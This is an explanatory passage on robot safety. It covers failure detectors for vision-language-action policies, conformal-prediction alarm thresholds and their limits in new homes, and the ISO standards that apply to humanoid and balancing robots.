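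A safety filter can lower a robot's success rate by pushing it off the paths in its demonstrations. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) trains the policy on more varied demonstrations so that it can continue after a filter alters its movements. The method aims to raise the probability that an attempt succeeds and stays safe throughout, which is a better measure than success alone.

### Detecting a failure before it happens

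A failure detector monitors the policy and raises an alarm when an attempt seems to be going wrong. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to compute a failure score from a VLA's internal encoding at each time step. The alarm sounds if the score exceeds a threshold, which SAFE sets with conformal prediction, a statistical method.

SAFE's threshold changes during the task, but a constant one is easier to explain. The developer records n successful attempts, notes the highest score in each, and sorts these maxima from lowest to highest. The threshold is the maximum in position

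k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the false-alarm rate that the developer will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 successes and α = 0.1, k is 90. If a new successful attempt comes from the same conditions, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

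The rounding matters when there are few recordings. With ten successes, the formula selects the highest maximum. A developer who used the second-highest instead would expect false alarms in 10% of successful attempts but get them in about 18% (2/11). *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) skips this correction and therefore describes its error rate as approximate.

The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures, so a detector that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. Researchers therefore also report the detection rate, the share of failed attempts that trigger an alarm. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) averages the detection rate with the share of successful attempts that trigger no alarm, and separately records how early each alarm came. Timing matters because the detection rate includes alarms that come too late to prevent harm, such as after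 the oil has spilled.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of successes. If a robot succeeds at 90% of 1,000 chores, the detector raises 80 real alarms and 90 false ones. If the robot improves to 99%, the detector raises 8 real alarms and 99 false ones. The detector's error rates haven't changed, but only about one alarm in 13 is now real, and an owner or remote operator may start ignoring the alarms.

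A new home weakens the guarantee because the ranking argument no longer holds. That argument requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new attempt with any recorded one would not change the statistics. Unfamiliar cupboards may raise the score even when the robot is doing well, and the false-alarm rate could then be far above 10%. The score may also stay low while the robot smoothly carries out the wrong task. *SAFECAST* (2026) extends SAFE to handle changes to the images, the instruction or both.

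*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) introduces FIPER, which raises an alarm only if the scene looks unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also uncertain, so a strange tablecloth alone does not stop the robot. In a home where everything looks unfamiliar, the first condition is nearly always true, so the alarm depends on the second and would not go off if the policy produced wrong actions with little uncertainty.

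A company could recalibrate the detector in each home. At α = 0.1, this takes at least nine successful attempts, and many more for a stable threshold. The new threshold would suit the conditions during recalibration, but a different lamp or a visiting toddler would change them again.

### ISO standards for three kinds of robot

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) classifies robots by where they work and how they move, and a humanoid does not fit neatly into the older categories.

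| Standard | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Revised in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, outside industry | Published |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Committee draft in mid-2026 |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to service and industrial robots | Working draft in January 2026 |

In February 2025, ISO published the third edition of ISO 10218-1, its standard for industrial robots (ISO, 2025). The standard does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, as ISO notes in its proposal for the balancing-robot standard. Most existing standards assume a robot that is fixed in place or stable when still, according to an IEEE (2025) report. Cutting the power is a sensible emergency response for such a robot.

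The balancing-robot standard is meant to fill this gap for workplaces. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard would be finished around mid-2028. In September 2026 Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid that it designed to work safely close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), but customers cannot yet check that robot against a finished ISO standard for balancing machines.

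Households will have to wait longer for equivalent rules. ISO limits the balancing-robot draft to industrial environments, and DIN, the German standards body, lists dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids among the hazards the draft leaves out. ISO 25874 should cover service robots used by people of any age or ability, according to *ISO/WD 25874*, a notice from DPS, Albania's standards office. But the standard sets only the requirements that service and industrial robots share, so a humanoid carrying hot oil through a family kitchen would probably still need its own rules.
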